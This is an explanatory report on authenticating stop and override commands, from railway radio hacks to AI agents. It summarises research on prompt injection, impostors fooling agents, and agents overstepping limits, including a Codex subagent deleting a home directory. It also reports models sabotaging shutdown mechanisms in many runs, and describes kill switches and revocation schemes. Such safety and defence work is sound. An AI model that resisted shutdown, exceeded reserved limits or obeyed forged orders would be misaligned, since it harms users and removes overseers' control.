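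The network treated the student's radio as one of the railway's own. Paganini (2026), in *Taiwan High-Speed Rail Emergency Braking Hack*, cites local reports that the railway had not changed its system settings for 19 years. Domino Theory reports that the railway had not changed its encryption keys for 19 years. These may be two versions of one claim, but neither the railway nor the prosecutors have published a technical account that would confirm this.

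It is also unclear whether the student had to break any encryption. heise online's *Student stopped Taiwanese high-speed trains after hacking into radio system* reports that researchers had disclosed serious weaknesses in this type of radio in 2023, but that nobody knows whether he used them. Crystal Tu, a researcher at a Taiwanese defence institute, told Domino Theory that he had probably obtained the settings without breaking the cryptography, and blamed poor device management. The indictment fits her explanation, since it accuses a second man of supplying a radio and settings. Prosecutors found no evidence that this man knew about the planned alarm.

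According to Taipei Times, a legislator told a parliamentary committee that the student had got through seven layers of verification. Seven layers may provide little more protection than one if they all rely on settings that leak at the same time and never change.

Staff discovered the deception by calling the radio that had sent the alarm, a spoken form of challenge and response, but the trains had already stopped by then. The person who answered gave contradictory replies and then switched the radio off. The railway checked the radios it had issued and found that none of them had sent the alarm. Network logs showed where the signal had come from, and police used surveillance cameras in the area to identify the student, according to heise online.

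According to 李, Taiwan's Railway Bureau inspected the company in May and found three weaknesses. The network could not detect two radios using the same identity, so the company added an alert for an identity that registers in two places within a short time. The bureau also criticised how the company managed identity numbers, so the company recalled every handset, issued new random numbers and encrypted the settings to make them harder to read out. Finally, the company tightened its rules on who looks after the radios.

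By September, the bureau had confirmed these repairs. It had also recommended more advanced authentication, which the company was still evaluating and planning. The repairs make a copied identity harder to obtain and easier to notice, but the new alert may miss a copy while the genuine handset is switched off, because there may be no duplicate on the network to detect.

### Poland's radio-stop signal

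Unlike Taiwan's railway, which could change its settings, Poland's has an analogue emergency signal, known as radio-stop, with no key to change. The incidents near Szczecin and in four regions in August 2023 were part of a longer series. By the evening of Monday 28 August, false signals had stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). Police arrested two men in eastern Poland, one of them a serving police officer, over signals sent on the Sunday morning, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023).

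The head of an association of Polish security officers said in Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions* that the network operator recorded several hundred cases of misuse of the signal a year and had long treated them as hooliganism. He argued that the August incidents did not exceed the normal number. That may be true of the annual count, but it also means the operator had plenty of evidence of the weakness before 2023.

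After the incidents, the president of the operator, PKP PLK, said it would speed up the replacement of analogue equipment with digital radio to end the misuse, according to Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio-stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi*. Three years later, the work was still under way. Developing Telecoms reported that PKP PLK had scheduled testing on the Central Railway Line, one of the country's most important, for August 2026. A separate PKP PLK announcement lists further lines in the rollout.

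*Wyzwania migracji do GSM-R* (Pawlik, 2018), a presentation, called for a formal risk assessment of replacing the analogue signal, covering both the network operator and the train companies. It singled out the function that brakes every train in an area. The old signal applies the brakes directly, whereas the corresponding function in the digital system is an emergency call. Switching off the analogue signal without replacing the automatic braking would remove a safety function along with a weakness. Trains that run on both old and new lines will probably need the analogue equipment until the last old line has changed over.

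### The American end-of-train link

American freight trains have a similar problem with the radio link between the locomotive and a device on the last wagon. The device reports on the rear of the train and can apply the brakes there on the locomotive's command. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, says that every version of the link has weak authentication. An attacker could stop a train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail. The agency knew of no such attack.

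The industry had known about the weakness for years. Neil Smith, one of two researchers whom CISA credits, found it in 2012 and worked with a predecessor of CISA to get it fixed. According to his account in SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*, the Association of American Railroads, which maintains the standard, would not accept laboratory results and wanted proof from real trains, which would have been difficult to obtain because of the possible consequences. In 2016, the association rejected a magazine article based on his findings as inaccurate. Eric Reuter, the other researcher, found the weakness in 2018 and presented it at a conference. Smith later learned that someone had reported it to the association as early as 2005.

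CISA published its advisory in July 2025, after Smith had submitted his findings again. Smith and CISA still disagree about the danger. Smith says an attacker could control the brakes from far away. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told SecurityWeek that an attacker would need access to the railway lines, specialised equipment and deep knowledge of the link, which makes widespread attacks less feasible. CISA's own advisory rates the complexity of an attack as low, but Butera was talking about widespread disruption, and attacking one train could be much easier than attacking trains across the country.

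Siemens, one of the manufacturers, says that the weakness is in the shared standard, that there are currently no plans to fix existing devices with software, and that the long-term solution is new equipment. One manufacturer could not add authentication alone, because its devices have to work with those of other companies. SecurityWeek reported that the industry expects to start upgrading about 25,000 devices in locomotives and 45,000 at the ends of trains in 2026. That start date is 14 years after Smith found the weakness and 21 years after the first report he knows of.

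### Renewing keys and switching off old channels

An operator of driverless taxis can change keys far more easily than a railway can recall radios, since it can send new keys over the mobile network. It still has to decide how long the taxis should accept both the old key and the new one. With a one-day overlap, a taxi that spends a week in a workshop will come back unable to recognise a genuine order, but a one-year overlap gives a thief with the old key up to a year to use it. A short overlap is safer if the operator can also load the new key another way, such as by connecting the taxi to a computer at the depot.

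Changing keys also limits the damage from leaks that nobody notices. If Taiwan's railway had replaced all its settings every year, stolen settings would have worked for a year at most. If it did leave them unchanged for 19 years, settings stolen in the first year could still have worked in the last. Certificates that expire force a change even if nobody remembers to make one. Revocation is faster, but only when somebody knows that a key has leaked.

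These measures all require a complete list of devices. If an update reaches 99 per cent of 1,000 taxis, ten still have the old key, and the operator needs to know which ten. The list should include the transmitters at dispatch centres and any spare equipment. Taiwan's railway could rule out its own radios as the source of the alarm because it knew which ones it had issued.

Logs help operators diagnose both attacks and ordinary faults. Bishop wrote of the Dallas sirens that "apparently there is no log of control commands", which, if true, would have made it harder to tell a replay from a break-in. A taxi operator should record each order's identifier and issuer, when the issuer signed it, when it arrived, whether the software accepted it and, if not, why. If many genuine orders fail the time check, a clock is probably wrong or the limit is too tight. These records would also settle disputes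 such as the one in Austin over how quickly Waymo closed the area.

Removing the old channel is the hardest part because some genuine users still depend on it. Dutch cities have this problem with their traffic signals, and the Polish and American railways have it too. As long as a receiver accepts commands from both channels, an attacker can avoid the secure one by using the old one. The organisation in charge therefore needs to find out who still uses the old channel, move them to the new one, and set a date after which receivers refuse the old commands. Before that date, it should also test that the new channel does everything the old one did, including functions that people use only in emergencies.

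For the fire dispatcher, the old channel is an ordinary email or phone call. Signed orders would do little to stop impostors if operators still acted on unsigned emails in the same way. Operators in California probably cannot refuse those emails, but they could act on signed orders automatically and confirm unsigned ones by calling the dispatch centre on a number they already have.

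## How AI agents judge who is giving them orders

An operator could replace the staff who read the dispatcher's emails with an AI agent that marks the area on a map and sends it to the taxis. That would save time, but it would change how the operator decides whom to obey. A language model receives the operator's rules, the dispatcher's order and an impostor's claim to be the dispatcher as text, and has to infer which of them is authoritative, whereas verifying a signature is a calculation with one right answer. The same difficulty arises when somebody wants to stop the agent itself.

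### How a model infers who wrote a text

Software normally labels each part of a model's input with its source, such as the user or a web page. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models rely on those labels in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They labelled identical passages as coming from each of five sources, then trained a simple classifier to identify a passage's label from a model's internal activity. Because the wording was the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels.

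They then gave four models real users' messages labelled as tool output, the text that a tool such as a web browser returns to an agent. Style outweighed the label: the classifier still put the probability that the text came from the user at 76 to 88 per cent, depending on the model, and the probability that it came from a tool at 20 per cent or less. A plain statement about who had written a passage could also shift the reading, as could the passage's position. The further a passage was from the start, the less it registered as a system instruction, the highest-ranking kind, and inserting extra labels made no difference.

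These readings predicted what agents did. The researchers made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak a file, using a web page that presented the same command in different ways. Attempts succeeded 2 per cent of the time when the command registered least strongly as the user's words, and 70 per cent when it registered most strongly. The researchers examined the internal activity of four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may distinguish sources better.

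An impostor who writes like a dispatcher could gain some of a dispatcher's authority over an AI agent. The agent might also be less likely to follow the operator's rule about whom to obey if that rule appears on page ten of its instructions.

### The ranking that developers train into models

OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) argued that models were vulnerable because they often gave an application developer's instructions the same priority as text from strangers. It proposed training models to rank their sources. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's current ranking, which has four levels. The table gives examples of how a taxi operator might use these levels.

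| Rank | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | System message, from the company that provides the model | General safety rules |
| 2 | Developer message, from whoever builds the application | The operator's rule that no closure may last more than a day |
| 3 | User message | A request from the operator's staff |
| 4 | Tool output | The dispatcher's email, fetched from the inbox |

The model is supposed to work down the list, keeping only the possible responses that satisfy the system message, then those that also satisfy the developer message, and so on. If obeying the next instruction would leave no response, the model should ignore that instruction. A staff member's request for a three-day closure conflicts with the operator's one-day limit, so the model should keep to the limit.

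To train this behaviour, Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning on GPT-5 Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. A second model wrote low-ranking instructions designed to make GPT-5 Mini break a high-ranking one, and a short program checked whether it had. Across 16 tests, GPT-5 Mini followed the higher-ranking instruction in an average of 94.1 per cent of cases after training, up from 84.1 per cent. The score rose from 84 to 95 per cent in conflicts between system and user messages, but stayed at 86 per cent in conflicts between system and developer messages.

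Models vary widely in whose instructions they follow when instructions conflict. *IH-Benchmark*, by McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. On average, the models followed the system message over the user 84.6 per cent of the time, but the user over instructions hidden in tool output only 69.6 per cent of the time. On the tool-output conflicts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100 per cent, and the weakest model reported in detail scored 5.4 per cent.

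One of their results bears directly on stop orders. When the system message banned all tool use and the user asked for something that needed a tool, the models obeyed the ban only 53.2 per cent of the time. When the ban covered a single tool, they obeyed it 89.5 per cent of the time. An order to stop everything resembles the ban on all tools, although these bans were in place from the start and did not interrupt work already under way.

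Some models may not give the system message priority. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared eight models on 41 pairs of conflicting instructions, placing the two instructions either in separate channels or together in the user's message. Three models gave an instruction extra weight when it came in the system message, but another three followed instructions placed there less often than the comparison predicted.

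### Why rank is not proof of identity

Even a model that followed the ranking perfectly could not identify who sent an order, because the ranking applies to channels, not people. Anyone who gets into a staff member's account can send messages with the user's rank. A real email from the dispatcher and a forged one both arrive through the inbox, so both have the lowest rank.

The two studies also imply different responses to such an email. Guo and colleagues' rule, read literally, lets an agent follow a low-ranking instruction that doesn't conflict with any higher-ranking one, so the agent would act on a forged closure order. McCauley and colleagues hold that tool output has no authority to issue new instructions, so an agent that met this standard would ignore an emailed order even from the real dispatcher. The operator could tell the agent to act on closure orders from the dispatch centre,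 but the agent would still have to work out which emails came from there.

The operator's software can verify who sent an order before the model sees it, for instance by checking the sender's certificate and passing only verified orders through a higher-ranking channel. The ranking would then be useful because the model would only have to follow a decision the software had already made.

### An impostor using the owner's name

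*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when an agent has to recognise its owner unaided. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with a group of agents and tried to make them fail. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and controlled its permissions. It ran on its own virtual machine, had an email account and files that served as its memory, and talked to people mainly through the chat service Discord.

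In the study's eighth case, a researcher called Chris owned an agent called Ash, which ran on the model Kimi K2.5. Another researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and said such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Discord gives every account an identification number that stays the same when the name changes. Ash noticed that the number didn't match Chris's and refused again.

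Next, the researcher opened a new private channel under the same false name. In that channel, Ash could not access the earlier conversation or the suspicions it had recorded, and it accepted the name without a further check. It went along with an order to shut the system down, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and handed over administrative access. Shapira and colleagues write in their summary that Ash complied with the shutdown, but they write in a caption that it began preparing for one, so it is unclear whether the system shut down.

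The display name was no better proof of identity than a name typed at the bottom of an email. The agent did not check the account's number against the owner's. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's number in the agent's standing instructions so that the check applies in every channel. This works on Discord, but an agent that also takes orders by email or telephone would need an equivalent for each.

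This is a single episode with one agent, from a study designed to find weaknesses, and it doesn't provide a failure rate. But it shows that a check that works in one conversation can be missing from the next. An operator with 1,000 agents could have thousands of conversations open at once, and an impostor needs only one in which the agent starts without the relevant history.

Another case in the study is closer to a command sent to a fleet. The agent Ash had adopted a shared document as its rules, and nobody had restricted who could edit it. After a researcher who was not Ash's owner changed the document, Ash tried to shut down other agents without checking who had made the change.

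### When one agent vouches for another

Operators increasingly divide work among several agents, so an order may pass through other agents before it reaches the one that acts on it. *PCM* (2026), a proposal for signed messages between agents, gives the example of an agent that asks another to refund $120 and says that a person named Alice has approved refunds of up to $200. The first agent may have invented the approval, or somebody may have tricked it. If the second agent accepts the claim without checking it, it will pay the refund in either case.

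Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its own powers on behalf of someone who lacks them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that an agent may treat a request from another agent as already approved. The wording of the request may not show whether the sender had the authority to make it. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) gives the example of a course instructor's agent, which may be entitled to announce a new deadline when a student's agent is not. The receiving agent can know this only from the local arrangements.

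Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, measured how signs of a sender's authority affect a model's choices. They gave models a claim, such as that somebody had approved an expense, and let them act on it, seek verification or do nothing. Each claim was true in one version of the task and false in another, but the model saw identical text in both. In 24 tasks, adding a sign that the sender had authenticated, delegated authority raised the share of false claims that Anthropic's Claude acted on by 33 to 42 percentage points, and Nvidia's Nemotron showed a similar rise. Both models also acted on more true claims, so the sign made them more likely to act without helping them tell true claims from false ones.

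A later experiment with 60 tasks complicates this. When the models were shown a verified identity without delegated authority, Nemotron acted on none of the false claims, down from half, while Claude stayed at zero and Meta's Llama at 98.3 per cent. Signs of identity evidently shift models' behaviour in different directions, so an operator cannot assume that one model's result holds for another.

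The models were also poor at judging proof of approval. When the proof was invalid, Nemotron still requested the action in 52.1 per cent of trials and Llama in 54.2 per cent. None of those requests took effect, because the tool for carrying out the action checked the proof independently.

### How displayed identity shifts authority

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) examined how the identity an agent displays affects the power another agent gives it. An orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to others, had four subagents to choose from. One had a harmful or careless goal, and the other three served the user. The orchestrator could change nothing itself, so damage could occur only if it authorised a subagent.

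The orchestrator saw a label for each subagent. The label might give the subagent's model or capability tier, or say whether it belonged to the orchestrator's own model family. The researchers could change the label independently of the model behind it. They built 1,890 tasks from 30 risky situations, such as a disk-cleaning tool that deletes too much, and collected 27,826 valid runs from 16 combinations of model and agent software.

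Swapping the family labels, so that outsiders appeared to be relatives and relatives outsiders, gave the risky subagent more influence at every stage:

| Share of tasks in which | True family labels | Reversed family labels |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator obtained the risky response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| The risky subagent was given work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| Its response became the main one | 23.8% | 31.7% |
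| Its response governed what the agents did | 18.1% | 25.3% |

The headline, "nearly three times as often", describes the first row, but the last row matters more for safety, and the increase there was about two-fifths. The labels may not explain the whole effect, because in the examples that Mao and colleagues print, the set of models behind the labels changed too.

Even when another subagent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on that response in 72.0 per cent of cases on average, and in at least 48 per cent in every system. An AI model judged these outcomes, and its judgements agreed well, but not perfectly, with those of human experts.

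Proving that the identity labels were genuine did not help. Mao and colleagues added attestation, which confirms that a displayed identity is true, in tests with one orchestrator model, Minimax-M3. The end-of-task harm score rose in all three kinds of agent software, from 17.6 to 24.1 in one, from 20.6 to 23.4 in another, and only from 16.7 to 16.9 in the third. A plausible reason is that attestation made the label more persuasive while the subagent behind it still gave bad advice. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, but the harm score still rose slightly in two of the three kinds of software.

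Identity checks can still be useful for override commands. A dispatcher's identity is relevant to whether the dispatcher may close a street, whereas a subagent's model family is weak evidence of whether its advice is safe. The experiment suggests that models should not decide for themselves how much authority a verified name deserves.

### Limits that disappear along the way

Agents can also exceed their authority when all of them are honest. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 600 ordinary office tasks in which the user had reserved certain actions, for instance by asking for a batch of payments to be prepared but not sent before approval. A single agent took a reserved action in 0.4 per cent of tasks. When supervisor agents divided the work among others, the rate was 11.7 per cent overall, rising from 2.7 per cent with one level of supervisors to 19.8 per cent with three.

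More than 70% of the lost restrictions disappeared at the first handover, when a supervisor restated the task in its own words. Xu and colleagues cite a real case from July 2026 in which a user asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to clean up one project folder and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory.

An override command could lose its limits in the same way. If the dispatcher orders taxis to avoid a block until the fire crew clears it, an agent that passes on only "avoid the block until it is clear" has changed who decides when the taxis can return. The original signature would still be valid, but only for the original order, which the last agent never saw.

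### The case for better training and identity checks

Developers can reply that these are weaknesses of particular models and set-ups, and that both are improving. The best evidence comes from a contest Guo and colleagues ran with 127 paid testers, who could refine their attacks and earned a bonus for success. The testers got the original GPT-5 Mini to violate its higher-ranking instructions in 36.2 per cent of tasks. Against the trained model, they succeeded in 11.7 per cent, despite making more attempts per task. Adding a second check on the model's answers lowered the figure to 7.1 per cent. The trained model also resisted messages that imitated a system message better than the original did, although the researchers had kept this kind of attack out of its training.

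The training included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and the model lost points for refusing them, so the improvement did not come from refusing everything. When the researchers left those requests out, the model became slightly more robust, but its average score for accepting legitimate requests fell from 95.0 to 83.1 per cent. For a fleet that also has to obey genuine stop orders, the small gain in robustness would not justify that loss.

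Identity checks have worked too. Ash recognised the impostor as long as it compared account numbers. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) describes a prototype that verifies each request between agents separately from the authority behind it. The prototype rejected 14 of 15 kinds of attack or misuse. The remaining test showed that it could not ensure that authority narrowed as agents passed it on. In a separate experiment, an agent that held the shared key for the authority records could alter them and produce a valid code, and giving 1,000 taxis the same secret creates the same weakness.

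To keep limits from being lost when a request is restated, Xu and colleagues compared each proposed action with the user's original request instead of the latest restatement. This reduced unauthorised actions in all six model configurations and lowered task completion by only 1.6 percentage points overall. Using a stronger model also helped. Supervised teams made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol took reserved actions in about 1 per cent of tasks, compared with 24.9 per cent when Sol supervised cheaper models. An operator who tests only the leading model would miss the higher rate in mixed teams.

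The reply is convincing about how often errors occur, but it is a weaker case for relying on the model to authenticate orders. Guo and colleagues' testers succeeded in about 0.4 per cent of individual attempts against the trained model. If each of 1,000 agents independently had the same chance of obeying a forged stop order, about four would obey it. But if the agents share a model, a message that works on one may work on most. The testers were attacking simple rules, such as keeping a PIN secret, so the rate for stop orders could be higher or lower.

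Attackers also adapt. When Guo and colleagues trained another model to attack the improved one, the attacker's success rate rose with training. Ye and colleagues argue that good test scores largely reflect familiarity with known attacks, and that a model that cannot reliably tell sources apart will keep failing on new ones. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score on tool output shows progress against a fixed set of attacks, but it does not show whether the model would resist new ones.

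Many operators still leave the decision to the model. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) found that three of four popular agent frameworks had no way to confine an agent to its assigned task, and that the fourth had only a partial one. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) found that adding its policy to the model's instructions helped only modestly, whereas enforcing the policy in separate software cut the success rate of attacks on one model from 36.3 to 5.5 per cent.

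Separate software also matters because a model may recognise who issued an order and still disobey it. In tests, some models have resisted genuine shutdown orders.

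## Building a stop that works outside the AI model

Suppose the taxi operator's AI agent, which reads the dispatcher's emails and closes streets to the fleet, starts closing the wrong streets. The operator can tell it to stop, but the model may not comply. Perez describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Most models were more likely to resist when that instruction was in the system message, which should take priority over the user's message.

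Those situations were contrived, and nobody knows how often models resist a shutdown in everyday use. In a more realistic benchmark that Perez cites, resistance to shutdown was among the least common kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16 per cent. Models can also obey too readily, as Ash did when a stranger used its owner's name. Whether a model resists or obeys too readily, the operator needs a stop that does not depend on what the model decides.

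### Acting on the program instead of the model

Perez divides an AI agent into a model and the program that runs it. The model only produces requests. To close Elm Street, it writes a request, and the program, which is conventional software, carries it out using the operator's account on the taxi control system. If the model writes a refusal to stop, or a request that would disable its off-switch, nothing happens unless the program acts on that text.

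The operator can therefore stop the agent by taking away what the program needs. It can cancel the program's credentials (the passwords and digital keys that give access to an account) so that the taxi control system refuses the next closure. It can also cut the program's network connection or withdraw the computing power that the model runs on. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require large firms to be able to take similar steps with their own systems.

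An agent that loses one account may still have others. Cutting off a model's computing power prevents it from writing new requests but does not cancel those it has already sent.

The stop also fails if the agent can undo it. A program that holds an administrator's password may let the model restore its own access. Perez concludes that a stop must rest on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority similarly advises that kill switches for OpenClaw, a popular program for running agents, should sit in a separate layer that the agent cannot tamper with.

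Software that can stop a system is a target for attackers. Perez recounts that investigators found the Triton malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state.

A service can also stop an agent without help from the agent's operator. During the July 2026 breach, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intruding agents without knowing where they came from, and OpenAI traced them to its own test four days later. But a service that shuts an agent out protects only itself, and the agent can continue elsewhere until somebody finds the program that runs it.

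### Commands, revocation and leases

To stop a group of agents, the operator's control centre writes and signs an order that identifies the agents, the action and the time. Software around the model checks the signature, the issuer's authority and the order's freshness. If all three are valid, the software stops carrying out the model's requests and shuts the model down. The model never needs to read the order, so an impostor's writing style has no effect on the decision.

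Revocation stops an agent by making the services it uses refuse its requests. An agent usually proves its permission with an access token, a piece of data that an authorisation server issues and other services accept. An administrator can set the server to withdraw the token and issue no more. Services that check the token with the server on every request will refuse the agent's next one. Others check only the token's signature and expiry time, which is quick and works offline, but they will accept a revoked token until it expires.

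Permission that lapses works like the short-lived certificates suggested for dispatchers, but lasts minutes instead of a day. Engineers call this short-term permission a lease, and the program regularly requests a renewal from the server. To stop the agent, the server does not renew the lease when it runs out.

| | Signed stop command | Revoked credentials | Permission that lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
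| What somebody must authenticate | The issuer of the command | The administrator who requests revocation, and the server that announces it | The agent that asks for renewal, and the server that grants it |
| When the stop takes effect | When the command arrives and the program acts on it | At the next request if services ask the server, otherwise when the token expires | When the current lease ends |
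| What happens if the network fails | The agent keeps running | Services that cannot reach the server must refuse everyone or risk accepting a revoked token | The agent loses its permission, even if nobody wanted to stop it |

The length of a lease determines both how fast the operator can stop an agent and how long the agent can keep running during an outage. Suppose a lease lasts five minutes and the program renews it every minute. If the operator decides to stop the agent just after a renewal, the agent keeps its permission for another five minutes, plus any error in the services' clocks. If the network fails, the agent has between four and five minutes left. An outage of less than four minutes stops no agents, and one of more than five minutes stops every agent it affects. A one-minute lease would stop a faulty agent sooner, but any outage longer than a minute would stop the whole fleet.

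Frequent renewal adds little traffic. A fleet of 1,000 agents that each renew once a minute sends about 17 requests a second. The larger drawback is that an attacker can halt the fleet by blocking renewals, without having to forge a stop command.

The longer a token lasts, the more damage an agent can do before it expires. Aylward (2026), in *AIGA Protocol*, proposes session tokens for agents that last just under an hour. An agent that wrongly closes one street a minute could close almost 60 before such a token expired. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for multi-agent systems, proposes that each grant of authority record the longest delay its issuer will tolerate before a revocation reaches everyone. For high-risk powers, it recommends short-lived grants that services check online.

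The three mechanisms serve as backups for one another. The operator could send a stop command and revoke the agents' tokens at 14:00, with five-minute leases as a fallback for any agent or service that missed both. The remaining agents would lose their permission by about 14:05, provided that every service they use enforces the leases.

### Off-switches in AI chips

Computing power is the hardest of these resources for software to restore. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small security blocks into every AI accelerator, the type of chip that trains and runs large models. The blocks let the chip work only if it has a signed authorisation. To prevent an old authorisation from being reused, each block produces a nonce, a number used only once, that the authorisation must match. An attacker who disabled one block would still have to disable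 all the others, which are spread throughout the chip and differ in design.

This is challenge and response in hardware, and the chip sends out about 10 kilobytes of nonces. Petrie expects even this small amount to worry owners who have cut their data centres off from outside networks, since any outgoing channel might leak secrets. Outsiders would also have to trust the people who designed the chip, manufactured it and loaded its keys.

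A flaw in the blocks could stop a chip that its owner is entitled to use. Petrie thinks manufacturers can reduce this risk with the methods they already use for other parts of a chip. If authorisations had to be renewed, an outage at the issuing authority would have the same effect as a lapsed lease, but on everything running on those chips.

A chip switch would be an imprecise tool for the taxi operator. The agent probably runs in a data centre on chips that also serve other customers, so stopping a chip would stop their work too. The proposal is better suited to its stated purpose of overseeing the most advanced AI development. It would also take a long time to have an effect, because new chips take years to design and manufacture, and even longer to replace those already in use.

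### AIGCSEP, a proposed protocol for stopping agents

The most detailed proposal for signed stop commands to agents is a protocol called AIGCSEP. *The Covenant* (Howlett, 2026) sets it out, along with rules for agents' identities and payments. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards. Howlett is the only author, and the IETF has not adopted the draft. Internet-Drafts last six months at most. This one is dated 8 June 2026 and expires on 10 December, and Howlett does not appear to have posted a newer version by early December.

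An issuer would choose from three levels of stop:

| Level | Effect | Who may restart the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0, suspend | Pauses the agent's outgoing calls, queues incoming requests and keeps its state | The same authority or a higher one |
| 1, terminate | Ends the session and cancels or flags unfinished transactions | The agent's operator, subject to any continuing restrictions |
| 2, halt | Stops everything at once without an orderly shutdown, and blocks new agents within the scope | The same authority or a higher one, with a signed order |

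The numbering is a little misleading, because an operator may restart an agent after a regulator terminates it, but a suspended agent can't resume until the regulator allows it. A regulator that wants an agent to stay stopped during an investigation should therefore suspend or halt it. All compliant systems would have to implement and test the first two levels, but not halting.

The scope of a command depends on the issuer's place in a hierarchy, which is nested like folders on a computer. In Howlett's example, the federal government contains the state of New Jersey, which contains a company, which contains its users and their agents. An issuer may stop only what is below it. A parent could suspend a child's AI, and a company could halt its entire fleet.

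This is much more precise than California's open-ended list of officials, but it depends on everyone agreeing on the hierarchy. Howlett's examples are not quite consistent. In one, the Federal Trade Commission halts a whole company, yet the sample hierarchy does not place the company under the commission. A sample list of those entitled to stop the company also omits the commission, so a receiver that followed the list would refuse the order. Howlett leaves governments to decide who holds authority at the top of each hierarchy.

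A chain of keys supports the hierarchy. The root authority's key lasts five to ten years, stays offline and can be used only when several people approve. It certifies the keys of agencies and companies, which last one to three years. A company's key certifies a "leash key" for each agent. The agent's handler holds this key, hides it from the AI and replaces it every month or every session. The AI process itself has only a session key, which lasts from minutes to hours.

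To terminate one agent, the company signs a stop command and sends it to the holder of the leash key. The holder then suspends the session key so that the agent can make no more calls. The vault, a protected store for the agent's passwords and payment details, blocks the agent's pending payments. The command takes effect through the agent's credentials, so it does not depend on how the model responds.

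One example breaks this separation by showing a user's order to suspend agents signed with a session key, the only kind of key an AI process can use. A receiver could not tell from the signature whether a person or an agent had given the order. This may be a mistake, since Howlett elsewhere bars AI processes from the part of the system that issues stops, but a system built from the example would have the same weakness.

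A signed log would record every stop, the evidence that prompted it, and the transactions it affected. Each entry would include a short value calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry would create a mismatch with the value in the next one. After a wrongful stop, investigators could see who had signed the order and what it had interrupted.

The draft is weaker on expiry and replay. Stop commands have a timestamp and a field for an expiry time, but the field is empty in the terminate and halt examples. In the suspend example, the order expires after 105 minutes, and Howlett does not specify whether the agent then resumes by itself or still needs a signed order. He also does not set a maximum age for commands or require a counter, nonce or single-use identifier. A receiver that implemented only the draft could accept a copy of an old halt order that the authority had already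 lifted.

Howlett requires a secure channel on which both ends prove their identity. This makes it harder for an outsider to insert a copied order, but it does not show the receiver whether an order is new. Implementers could add the time limits and record of identifiers that protect the taxis from replays.

If an agent ignores a stop, the authority can revoke its badge, a signed credential that the agent has to present to every participating service. The services check badges against a public registry and turn away any agent whose badge is no longer valid. The agent can keep running on the computers it already has, but it can't buy anything or use those services. Howlett calls this isolation a silo. A silo contains an agent that depends on outside services, but an agent with its own computers and accounts at services outside the scheme would lose much less.

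The registry also affects how fast the stop works. Howlett describes the checks as real-time and recommends that each take less than half a second, but he also lets services reuse an earlier answer for a period chosen by the registry's operator, with no maximum. A revoked agent might keep its access for that long. If the registry went down, services that followed the rule strictly would have to refuse every agent once their stored answers expired, so a single outage could have the same effect as an order to halt them all.

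### A product on sale and work on standards

Products on the market do less than AIGCSEP proposes. Okta, which manages logins and permissions for other organisations, offers a kill switch for AI agents. According to Okta's undated support page, an administrator operates the switch by manually disabling the agent's record, then the application linked to it, and then the authorisation server that issues the agent's tokens.

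After all three steps, the agent cannot obtain new tokens, but its existing tokens work until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them. An agent with an hour-long token could therefore keep closing streets for most of an hour after the administrator finishes the steps. The third step may also affect other agents that depend on the same authorisation server.

Nothing triggers the switch automatically, even if the agent breaks a policy or behaves strangely. Okta tells customers who want a near-real-time response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for staff. It plans to add automatic triggers but had not released any when it wrote the page. Stopping an agent therefore takes at least as long as a person needs to notice the alert, log in and follow the steps. The advantage of a manual switch is that a forged or mistaken alert can't stop the fleet unless an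 administrator acts on it.

The US standards institute, NIST, is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026), and invited comments until 2 April on how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and what would count as strong authentication for an agent. It received more than 600 formal responses, which have shaped plans for a demonstration project, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session description from Identiverse. That suggests strong interest, but a demonstration project is some way from a standard that a taxi operator could require from its suppliers.

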